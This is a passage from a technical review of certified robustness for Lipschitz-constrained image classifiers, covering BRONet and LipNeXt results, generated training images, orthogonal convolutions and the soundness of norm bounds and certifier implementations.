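| CHORD LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| With LA loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| With ℓ2-norm pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
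| With BRO layers (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The LA loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained in certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Norm pooling raised clean accuracy by one point but certified accuracy by only 0.1 points at 72/255 and 108/255, where the BRO layers added 1.1 and 0.8 points respectively.

The order of the changes could have influenced these shares, but Lai and colleagues also trained BRONet without the LA loss. That version certified 36.4% at 36/255, so the pooling and the BRO layers together add 1.1 points without the LA loss and 1.0 with it. The loss and the architecture seem to help nearly independently.

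The half-point effect of the BRO layers is small. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. They used CIFAR, whose test set is a fifth the size of ImageNet's validation set, so the variation on ImageNet may be smaller. Lai and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs but did not publish the spread.

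### Seven kinds of backbone

Lai and colleagues also compared backbone layers on CIFAR while keeping the rest of CHORD LiResNet the same. All the networks used generated images and the LA loss. Three of the orthogonal designs had shallower backbones so that they would fit into memory.

| Backbone layer | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, at 108/255 |
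|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 76.4% | 47.6% | 26.3% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 77.7% | 48.7% | 27.5% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 million | 76.6% | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| SLL | 12 | 83 million | 76.8% | 47.6% | 27.0% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 78.2% | 48.9% | 27.8% |
| Convolution with Lipschitz penalty | 12 | 83 million | 78.1% | 48.9% | 27.6% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 78.3% | 49.1% | 27.2% |

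BRO leads at 36/255, but only by 0.2 points over LiResNet's own penalized convolutions, and it falls behind them at 108/255 on CIFAR-100. Its clearest advantage is that it needs 15 million fewer parameters for the same accuracy. More surprisingly, the LOT network comes within two points of the best result on both data sets with only two backbone layers. Once a network has eight dense layers and is trained on many generated images, its convolutional backbone seems to matter much less than it did in the original LiResNet.

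### An orthogonal network without Fourier transforms

In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) build the kernel of an orthogonal convolution directly, without Fourier transforms. They combine orthogonal kernels that cover one or two pixels until the result has the desired size. The result is orthogonal because applying orthogonal maps in succession gives another orthogonal map. For layers that shrink the feature map, they add a kernel whose width equals its stride. Its patches don't overlap, so in this case an orthogonal matrix gives an orthogonal convolution.

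Once built, the kernel runs as an ordinary convolution, and the computation needed to build it doesn't grow with image size or batch size. In a ResNet-34 with 224 × 224 images, a training step took 1.13 times as long as without the constraint at a batch size of 512, and 1.75 times as long at a batch size of 128. At the smaller batch size, a step took 4.3 times as long with Cayley layers and 4.9 times as long with SOC.

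Boissin and colleagues also tested on ImageNet, where their 53-million-parameter network with efficient orthogonal convolutions reached 42.1% clean accuracy and 26.3% certified accuracy at 36/255. The original LiResNet certified 35.0%. The two networks also differ in layout and loss, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the layers. On CIFAR-10, Boissin and colleagues put their convolutions into Hu and colleagues' training recipe and certified 75.0%, about three points less than CHORD LiResNet.

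When they tuned the loss for accuracy instead, a network of the same design classified 68.2% of ImageNet correctly and certified none of it at 36/255. Similarly, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) changed one number in the loss to train the same network on CIFAR-10 to either 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy or 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can therefore classify well, but its accuracy falls when it is also trained for large margins.

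### Making and mixing generated images

The largest single improvement came from the training data. Hu and colleagues generated images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Their models also take a class as input, so every generated image comes with a label. For CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, they trained each diffusion model only on that benchmark's training set.

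The label is sometimes wrong, because the model may draw something that doesn't resemble the requested class. To filter out such images, Hu and colleagues took a classifier that other researchers had trained on 940 million photographs and retrained its last layer on the benchmark. They discarded the 20% of generated images to whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. Each training batch then combined real and generated images in a fixed ratio, which had a large effect on certified accuracy at 36/255:

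| Real : generated images per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Training on generated images alone beat training on real images alone by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.6 on CIFAR-100. Altstidl and colleagues found the same for the two networks in which they varied the ratio of real to generated images. The quality of the generated images matters less, since switching from an older diffusion model to a newer one improved certified accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.9 points.

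For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues generated two million images with the diffusion model EDM2 and filled half of each batch with them. They do not describe any filtering.

| ImageNet | Clean, without → with generated images | Certified at 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 47.3 → 50.9% | 35.3 → 38.4% | 16.9 → 18.9% |
| BRONet with LA loss | 49.3 → 52.3% | 37.6 → 40.7% | 19.6 → 21.6% |

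Certified accuracy rose by the same amount for both networks, 3.1 points at the smaller radius and 2.0 at the larger. Clean accuracy rose by about as much, so the networks mostly learned to classify more images correctly. The share of correct predictions they could certify at 36/255 rose by only about one point. Hu and colleagues had already reached 38.3% with two million images from a different generator, which suggests the choice of generator made little difference here too.

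The comparison may not be entirely fair, because Lai and colleagues kept the number of epochs and the total batch size the same. If an epoch still means one pass through the real photographs, filling half of each batch with generated images doubles the number of training steps. Some of the 3.1 points could then come from longer training.

### Equal training time on CIFAR

Altstidl and colleagues avoided this problem by processing the same number of images per epoch in every run, with 70% of them generated. Their generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and they did not filter its output. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for a 40-layer LOT network and an 18-block LiResNet.

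| CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Real only | 1 million generated | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 200 | 64.5% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| LOT | 600 | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| LiResNet | 800 | 65.1% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| LiResNet | 2,400 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

Tripling the training time barely changed the results when the network trained only on real images, but added between one and two points when it also trained on generated images. If the same holds on ImageNet, longer training alone would not explain Lai and colleagues' gain, although it may have helped the networks use the generated images.

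Networks that overfitted more without generated images gained more from adding them. Altstidl and colleagues measured overfitting as the difference between clean accuracy on training and test images. This difference almost disappeared after training with generated images.

### Too little capacity or too little data

This result seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who believe that Lipschitz networks underfit. They think generated images help because these are easier than real ones and leave the network fewer hard images to memorize. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

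Prach and Lampert tested the capacity explanation. They trained two networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, without augmentation and with a large-margin loss. Both fitted the training set almost perfectly but did much worse on test images. One, made only of dense layers, certified nearly all the training images even at ε = 1. Even with ordinary augmentation, a convolutional network certified 93% of the training images at ε = 36/255 but only 62% of the test images, so capacity was not the limit there. They add that such overfitting takes many epochs, which may be why Hu and colleagues did not see it in shorter runs.

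When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same total computation, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Training longer on the same images helped much less.

Prach and Lampert also offer a reason why robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification. In their example, each input has many large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by using only the tiny coordinate. A small perturbation can change that coordinate's sign, so a robust classifier must learn the arbitrary rule from examples. They proved that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

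CIFAR-10 is less extreme but has a similar structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left 2% of the total variance. A standard network still classified about 85% of test images correctly from what remained. A robust network can make little use of such small signals and has to generalize from the larger ones.

Neither explanation has been tested in a comparable way on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes. Certified accuracy on the training set would help distinguish the two explanations, but Lai and colleagues report only validation results.

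### What a generator can add

A diffusion model trained on the same images as the classifier adds no new observations of the world. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, some outside information did enter through the filter, which used a classifier trained on 940 million other photographs. But filtering had only a small effect on certified accuracy, and Altstidl and colleagues obtained their gains without it, so most of the benefit must come from something other than outside information.

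The benefit of generated images plausibly comes from the generator's built-in assumptions about images. To produce convincing new pictures, the generator has to learn which changes in pose, colour and background leave an object recognizable. Each sample turns some of that knowledge into a labelled example, much like elaborate data augmentation. Lipschitz classifiers seem to have few useful assumptions of their own. When Prach and Lampert trained for long enough, a convolutional network and a purely dense one had very similar certified accuracy, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary image classification.

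As this would predict, generated images help much less than the same number of new photographs. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, four million generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%. At five points per doubling, that gain would take about 160,000 real images in total, roughly three times the original training set. This estimate is rough because Prach and Lampert measured the five points on smaller data sets and with other networks.

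The gains should also level off as additional generated images add less new information. Altstidl and colleagues saw almost no difference between one million and ten million images. Prach and Lampert found that gains continued beyond the size of the original training set but shrank if the network stayed the same size, so a larger classifier might benefit more from the same generator. Both groups used two million images on ImageNet and did not vary the number, so their results don't show whether more images would raise certified accuracy above 40.7%.

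## Billion-parameter networks without convolutions

LiResNet gained little from growing beyond a dozen blocks or 512 channels, so the gains up to 2025 came mainly from loss functions, dense layers and generated images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues instead trained much larger ImageNet networks, with one and two billion parameters, about 12 and 25 times as many as BRONet has. They replaced convolutions with matrix multiplications and fixed shifts. They also dropped the Lipschitz penalty because their optimizer keeps every weight matrix orthogonal.

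### Updates that turn the weights

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix W itself, whereas CHORD and BRO layers convert a free matrix into an orthogonal one on each forward pass. LipNeXt's forward pass is therefore an ordinary matrix multiplication, but updating W is difficult. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the usual step to W − αG almost always produces a matrix that isn't orthogonal.

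To stay in the set, a small change has to be a kind of rotation. Multiplying W by I + A changes WᵀW from I to

(I + A)ᵀ(I + A) = I + A + Aᵀ + AᵀA.

For small A the last term is negligible, and the two before it cancel exactly when A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). The optimizer therefore keeps only the skew-symmetric part of the gradient, as seen from W:

A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW).

It then updates W to W·exp(−αA), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯ is the matrix exponential. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is exactly orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too. For example, the exponential of the skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0) is a rotation by the angle θ. Brau and colleagues call this manifold optimization and list other ways to return to the set of orthogonal matrices after a step, including the Cayley transform.

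LipNeXt combines this with Adam, which divides each entry of the averaged gradient by the typical size of that entry. The averaged gradient remains skew-symmetric after this division because its entries (i, j) and (j, i) have the same square, so Adam divides both by the same number.

Computing the exact exponential of a matrix with thousands of rows takes too long to do at every step, so Hu and colleagues use a short Taylor series, which gives a matrix that is only nearly orthogonal. With the terms up to A²/2, for example, an update that turns a plane by 0.1 radians (about 6°) also stretches it by a factor of 1.0000125. Over the roughly 1,250 steps of an ImageNet epoch in batches of 1,024, such updates would stretch the plane by 1.6%. If one matrix in each of 32 blocks stretched by this much and the stretched directions lined up, the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.65 instead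 of 1.

LipNeXt corrects the drift once per epoch using a singular value decomposition (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. It replaces W with UVᵀ, which sets all singular values to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to W. An SVD is slow, but running it once per epoch adds little to training time.

Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, which LiResNet's training used too, to orthogonal matrices. Lookahead normally moves the weights back along a straight line, which can make them non-orthogonal. For example, the straight-line average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length. The orthogonal matrix halfway between the two is a 45° turn.

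All of this works on square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution's Lipschitz constant at 1, so LipNeXt has to mix information across the image another way.

### The block

Like LiResNet, LipNeXt turns an image into a grid of positions, each with a vector of C channels. One block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

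where X is the grid of vectors, R and M are orthogonal C × C matrices that act on each position separately, b is a bias and σ is the activation. The positional embedding p and the shift S are explained below.

S moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, another sixteenth down, another left and another right. The remaining three quarters stay where they are. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the opposite side (circular padding). The one-billion-parameter network has 4,096 channels, so 256 move in each direction. S has no weights and only reorders numbers, so it preserves length.

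R determines which combinations of channels move, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Without S, R and Rᵀ would cancel. The program merges M and Rᵀ into a single matrix, so each block uses two matrix multiplications per position. A block with C channels has 2C² matrix weights, compared with 9C² for a 3 × 3 convolution of the same width, and 32 blocks with 4,096 channels have 1.07 billion in total.

The LipNeXt block has no skip connection. Its orthogonal matrices preserve the norms of both the signal and the gradient, so a deep network can train without skip connections. Adding one would bring back the problem of bounding the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x).

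The positional embedding p is one trainable number per position, which the block adds to every channel at that position. Adding a constant doesn't change the difference between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same. Without p, the blocks would treat every position alike, and the network's final pooling doesn't depend on position, so the network would give identical scores to a photograph and to a copy with its top row of patches moved to the bottom.

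The activation, β-Abs, replaces the first βC channels with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged, with β = 0.75 by default. With β = 0.5, it is MinMax in rotated coordinates. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45° gives ((1 − 3)/√2, (1 + 3)/√2) = (−1.41, 2.83). Making the first number positive and rotating back gives (3, 1), the larger value followed by the smaller. Anil and colleagues had already shown that MinMax and the absolute value are equally expressive under a spectral norm constraint. They describe the absolute value as folding space along the coordinate axes, and a rotation before and after it allows a fold along any hyperplane.

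After the last block, the network applies BRONet's norm pooling to each channel, treating the whole grid as a single patch. The pooled vector contains the strength of each channel's response, but not its location or sign. Hu and colleagues use this pooling in place of LiResNet's neck because the neck's matrices aren't square.

### When a length-preserving convolution is a shift

Hu and colleagues justify the fixed shifts with a theorem about convolutions on a single channel. Many modern networks use depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and leave other layers to mix the channels. According to the theorem, such a convolution with circular padding preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then has nothing to learn, because it only shifts its input and possibly changes the sign.

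The published proof has a gap. It correctly shows that if the convolution preserves length, the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and the entries themselves add up to 1 or −1. For N nonzero entries k₁ to k_N, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(Σk_i)² ≤ N·Σk_i², or 1 ≤ N.

This is true of any kernel with at least one nonzero entry, so it rules nothing out. The proof then treats the two sides as equal, which would require all the entries to be the same and N to be 1.

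The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) on a circular row of three pixels. Its squared entries sum to 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, and its dot product with itself shifted by one or two pixels is 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0. The kernel and its two shifts are the columns of the convolution's matrix, so the matrix is orthogonal even though the kernel has three nonzero entries.

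In signal processing, a perfect sequence is one whose dot product with every nonzero circular shift of itself is zero. *Quaternionic Perfect Sequences and Hadamard Matrices* (2026) gives the example (1, −1, −1, −1), which, when halved, is a length-preserving kernel on a row of four pixels. *New Infinite Families of Perfect Quaternion Sequences and Williamson Sequences* (2019) describes perfect arrays, the two-dimensional version. The kernel with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) preserves length on a 2 × 2 grid.

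In all these examples the kernel is as large as the grid, and the theorem becomes true once the grid is at least 2k − 1 positions wide and high for a k × k kernel. Suppose the kernel has two or more nonzero entries, and let a be the first and b the last in reading order. Shift a copy of the kernel so that its a lies on the original's b. On a grid this large the copy can't wrap around and overlap the original from the other side, so no other nonzero entries overlap and the dot product of the two is ab, which is not zero. The kernel and its shifted copy are the convolution's responses to two different single pixels, which are perpendicular as vectors. A linear map that preserves length would keep them perpendicular, so this convolution doesn't preserve length.

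A 3 × 3 kernel needs only a 5 × 5 grid, and LiResNet's grid is 16 × 16, so the gap does not affect the design. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same threshold in a more general setting. Once the grid is at least 2k − 1 wide, whether a circular convolution is orthogonal depends only on its kernel, not on the grid's size. They also proved that with zero padding, which fills in zeros beyond the edges, an orthogonal convolution of the usual kind cannot mix positions, because only the centre of each kernel can be nonzero.

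The theorem doesn't extend to convolutions that mix channels. Take two channels on a circular row, move the part they have in common, (u + v)/2, one pixel to the right in both, and leave the rest in place. The first channel becomes

u′(i) = ½(u(i) − v(i)) + ½(u(i − 1) + v(i − 1)).

The common part and the rest are perpendicular, so moving one of them preserves the total length. But each new channel depends on two pixels of each original channel, with weights of ½ or −½, and none of the four small kernels is a shift.

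In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) built their BCOP layers from steps of this kind. Each step shifts the part of the channels that lies in a subspace by one position and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In one dimension, such steps and one orthogonal matrix can produce every orthogonal convolution, but in two dimensions their construction misses some.

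LipNeXt's RᵀSR has the same form, with five subspaces instead of two. Each position receives a projection of its own vector and one from each of its four neighbours, which is equivalent to a convolution with a plus-shaped kernel. Mathematically, then, every block contains an orthogonal convolution that mixes channels, a case the theorem does not cover. Hu and colleagues call LipNeXt "convolution-free", which is accurate for the program because it never slides a kernel across the grid.

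In both BCOP and LipNeXt, gradient steps can rotate the subspaces but cannot change their dimensions, because these are whole numbers. This is why the set of orthogonal convolutions has many disconnected components, as Li and colleagues proved. They gave each subspace half of the channels in BCOP, while the designer of a LipNeXt network has to choose how many channels to shift.

### Which parts matter on CIFAR

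Hu and colleagues tested their design choices on a network with 32 blocks, 2,048 channels and 256 million parameters, trained without generated images. Each row of the table lists a change to the standard design and the resulting certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Change to LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| No shift | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| All channels shifted | 67.4% | 39.1% |
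| No positional embedding | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Zero padding | 72.6% | 43.7% |
| Zero padding, no positional embedding | 72.4% | 43.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 72.9% | 43.8% |
| β = 1 | 72.5% | 43.2% |
| MinMax | 72.7% | 43.5% |
| No SVD repair | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| No Lookahead | 72.4% | 43.5% |

Only the shift makes a large difference. Without it, the network processes each patch separately and compares patches only through the pooled totals. It still certifies 53.6% of CIFAR-10, about five points less than GloRo's convolutional network did in 2021.

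Shifting every channel lowers accuracy by about five points on both data sets. Hu and colleagues suspect that information about where features came from is then lost. Another possible reason is that the network splits in two. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and every channel moves by one position in every block, information from a black square is on a white square after one block and back on a black one after two. Wrapping around the edge doesn't change this if the grid has an even number of rows and columns. Information from black squares would never mix with information from white squares before the final pooling, so the network would in effect consist of two separate halves. Leaving even a few channels in place removes the problem.

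The padding results fit the idea that the network needs positional information. Without a positional embedding, zero padding does slightly better than circular padding, presumably because the zeros mark the edges. With an embedding, circular padding does better; it preserves the signal's norm, whereas zero padding discards whatever moves off the grid.

These differences are small, however, and so are those between the activations. MinMax and β-Abs with β = 0.5 differ only by a rotation, which the neighbouring matrices can largely absorb, yet their results differ by 0.2 and 0.3 points. A pure absolute value (β = 1) isn't less expressive in principle either. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) proves that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent the same functions on a bounded region with the absolute value as with sorting.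 For instance, a large bias can keep a channel positive, so that the absolute value leaves it unchanged. The advantage of β = 0.75, if it is real, must therefore come from training. Apart from the two changes to the shift, no change in the table lowers the result by more than 1.1 points, which is little more than the variation between training runs that Altstidl and colleagues reported. But all the changes lower the result on both data sets, which makes pure chance less likely.

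### ImageNet results

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ε = 36/255 and ε = 1, using the EMMA loss and no generated images. Training times are in minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs. They trained the largest network on 16 GPUs and converted its time to the eight-GPU equivalent.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, ε = 1 |
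|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0% | 18.8 / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | – | 52.3 / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3% | 40.2 / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2% | 41.0 / 22.4% |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per training epoch. If its grid is 16 × 16, like LiResNet's, it performs about 275 billion multiplications per image, nearly 30 times as many as LiResNet, yet an epoch takes only 1.7 times as long. LipNeXt consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications in 16-bit arithmetic, which GPUs are built to perform. LiResNet can't use that format reliably, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which the common training software has no equally compact format. These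 training times don't show whether the certificates remain valid after training in 16-bit arithmetic.

At ε = 36/255, LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy comes from classifying more images correctly. The two-billion-parameter network certifies 72% of its correct predictions, compared with 76% for BRONet without generated images and 77% for LiResNet. The contrast is greater at ε = 1, where LipNeXt has more than twice LiResNet's clean accuracy but certifies 55% of its correct predictions, compared with LiResNet's 76%. This may be partly because LipNeXt's training radius rises less far above the test radius than LiResNet's did, and a smaller training radius favours clean accuracy.

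### Width and depth

To study size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at ε = 1. With 32 blocks, certified accuracy rose steadily with width:

| Channels | Parameters, approximately | Clean | Certified at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 67 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 136 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 268 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 537 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
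| 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.9 at ε = 36/255.

Increasing depth improved certified accuracy less than increasing width. At 2,048 channels, certified accuracy was 22.4% with 8 blocks, 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Quadrupling the parameters of the 32-block network added 0.6 points when the network was made deeper and 3.8 when it was made wider.

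In another series, Hu and colleagues fixed the size at one billion parameters. The best network, with 32 blocks of 4,096 channels, certified 30.0%, and the worst, with 8 blocks of 8,192, certified 28.6%. A network with 128 blocks of 2,048 channels appears in both this series and the depth series, but it certified 28.9% in this one and 26.8% in the other. The paper doesn't explain this 2.1-point difference, which is larger than the 1.4-point range of the fixed-size series, so the evidence that 32 blocks is the best depth is weak. The trend with width is much larger and more regular.

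### Architecture or size

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks at ε = 1. That figure compares a network of two billion parameters with the original LiResNet, which has 51 million. The table has no BRONet result for that radius, and nobody has published an ImageNet comparison between LipNeXt and an earlier design of the same size.

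At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's lead over BRONet depends on whether BRONet was trained with generated images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without them, but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with them, despite having 25 times as many parameters. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt is slightly behind BRONet trained with them. This second comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage, because it was trained without generated images and might gain from them too. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 and 7.1 points.

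The smaller data sets do allow a comparison at similar size, here without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68–75 million | 70.6% | 42.5% | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 71.2% | 45.9% | 41.3% | 32.0% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 43.3% | 44.1% | 35.0% |

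At equal size, LipNeXt leads by 0.6, 1.1 and 3.0 points in certified accuracy at radius 36/255, though not all of the lead is due to the blocks, because the losses and optimizers also differ. Quadrupling the size adds 2.0 to 3.0 points at that radius but lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy continued to rise but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting on small data sets. With generated images, a network of 512 million parameters again did better than one of 256 million.

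The three-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet can't carry over unchanged to ImageNet, because a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt would then reach 40.6%, above the 40.3% that the one-billion-parameter network achieved.

The 400-class runs allow a rough estimate of the effect of size at ε = 1. The smallest network certified 7.1 points less than the billion-parameter network, or 76% as much. If either the difference or the ratio held on all 1,000 classes, where LipNeXt certified 21.1%, a LipNeXt with 67 million parameters would certify between 14% and 16%. LiResNet certified 14.2% with 51 million. By this estimate, most of the 8 points come from size and at most two from the architecture itself.

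Architecture and size are not independent, though. LiResNet stopped improving with extra blocks and channels on CIFAR, and it needs 32-bit arithmetic on ImageNet, so a LiResNet with a billion parameters would train slowly and might not be much better than a small one. LipNeXt's main contribution may be that it makes large networks practical to train and continues to improve with width. Testing this would require training a large LiResNet or BRONet on ImageNet, which nobody has done. Training the small LipNeXt on all 1,000 classes would be much easier, since Hu and colleagues have already trained it on 400 and each epoch would take only about two and a half times as long.

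## Whether the certificates are sound and how tight they are

If K_ji bounds the slope of a margin, no perturbation shorter than the certified radius can change the prediction. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but a program computes K_ji in a finite number of steps with rounded numbers. If the computed value is too small, the program can certify images it should reject, while a value that is too large leaves the certificates valid but makes the certified radii smaller than they could be.

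### Stopping power iteration early

Power iteration measures how much a matrix stretches one particular vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so an unfinished run underestimates the norm. Dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant that is too small then overestimates the radius. The product bound multiplies the layers' norms, so their errors compound. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 12 layers, the product is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886 of its correct value, and every radius comes out about 13% too large. A certified radius of 36/255 would then guarantee robustness only up to about 32/255.

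*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to compute the norms of the layers in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For one layer, a method that used 50 rounds of power iteration gave 2.03, about 1% below the correct value of 2.05.

Power iteration needs more rounds to separate the directions of the two largest singular values when those values are closer together. A program usually stops when the estimate appears to have stopped changing, so it can stop too early if the estimate is still rising very slowly. Nearly orthogonal layers limit the resulting error. For a square matrix, the estimate is at least the smallest singular value, whatever vector the program uses, so if all the singular values lie between 0.99 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1%.

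### Bounds from above

Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Replacing a matrix G with GᵀG squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After n such steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the norm of the original matrix.

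For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the Frobenius norm is √5 ≈ 2.236. One step gives singular values of 4 and 1 and a bound of 2.031, and the next lowers the bound to 2.001. A program can stop at any point and still have a valid bound.

Delattre and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random matrices of 2,000 × 1,000 entries. The last column shows the effect of having this average error in each of 12 layers.

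| Method | Average error in the norm | Time | Error in the radius after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms | 49% too large |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10 ms | 1.7% too large |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms | 0.003% too large |
| Gram iteration, 10 rounds | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms | 0.008% too small |

Gram iteration builds and multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration only applies the layer to a vector. For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices that the Fourier transform produces. A block of the original ImageNet LiResNet has 256 of them. Ten rounds on these take roughly as many multiplications as passing a batch of 1,024 images through the block, which would be a lot of computation to add to every training step. Certification needs the calculation only once, so a developer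 can train with power iteration and certify with Gram iteration.

### A formally verified certifier

Even a correct method can have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks by mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They proved three properties of the code:

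- The Gram iteration routine never returns less than the true norm of a matrix.
- The constants that the program computes bound the slope of every margin.
- If the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, then for any input that produces those scores, no perturbation of length ε or less changes the predicted class.

The proofs take a few standard facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms. The program calculates with exact fractions, but to keep them from growing too long, it truncates them to 16 decimal places and adds the largest possible error to the bound.

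Tobler and colleagues found three faults in GloRo's reference code. One is in the power iteration, which divides a vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for a layer with a norm near 1, but in a layer with tiny weights the added 10⁻⁹ can exceed the vector's length, and the estimate of the layer's norm then shrinks with every iteration.

They demonstrated the fault on the MNIST handwritten digits, using an ordinary network without robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. An attack within that radius changed the prediction on 8,682 of the certified test images.

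The code also mishandles ties when computing the score of ⊥. It leaves out every class tied for the highest score, instead of only the predicted class. An input that gives all classes the same score therefore receives a certificate at every radius, although it lies on the decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining fault is in rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero, and the code certifies everything.

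An attacker could exploit these faults by publishing a doctored model or submitting a crafted input, but they hardly affect benchmark results. Tobler and colleagues also trained three networks with GloRo and certified them with both programs:

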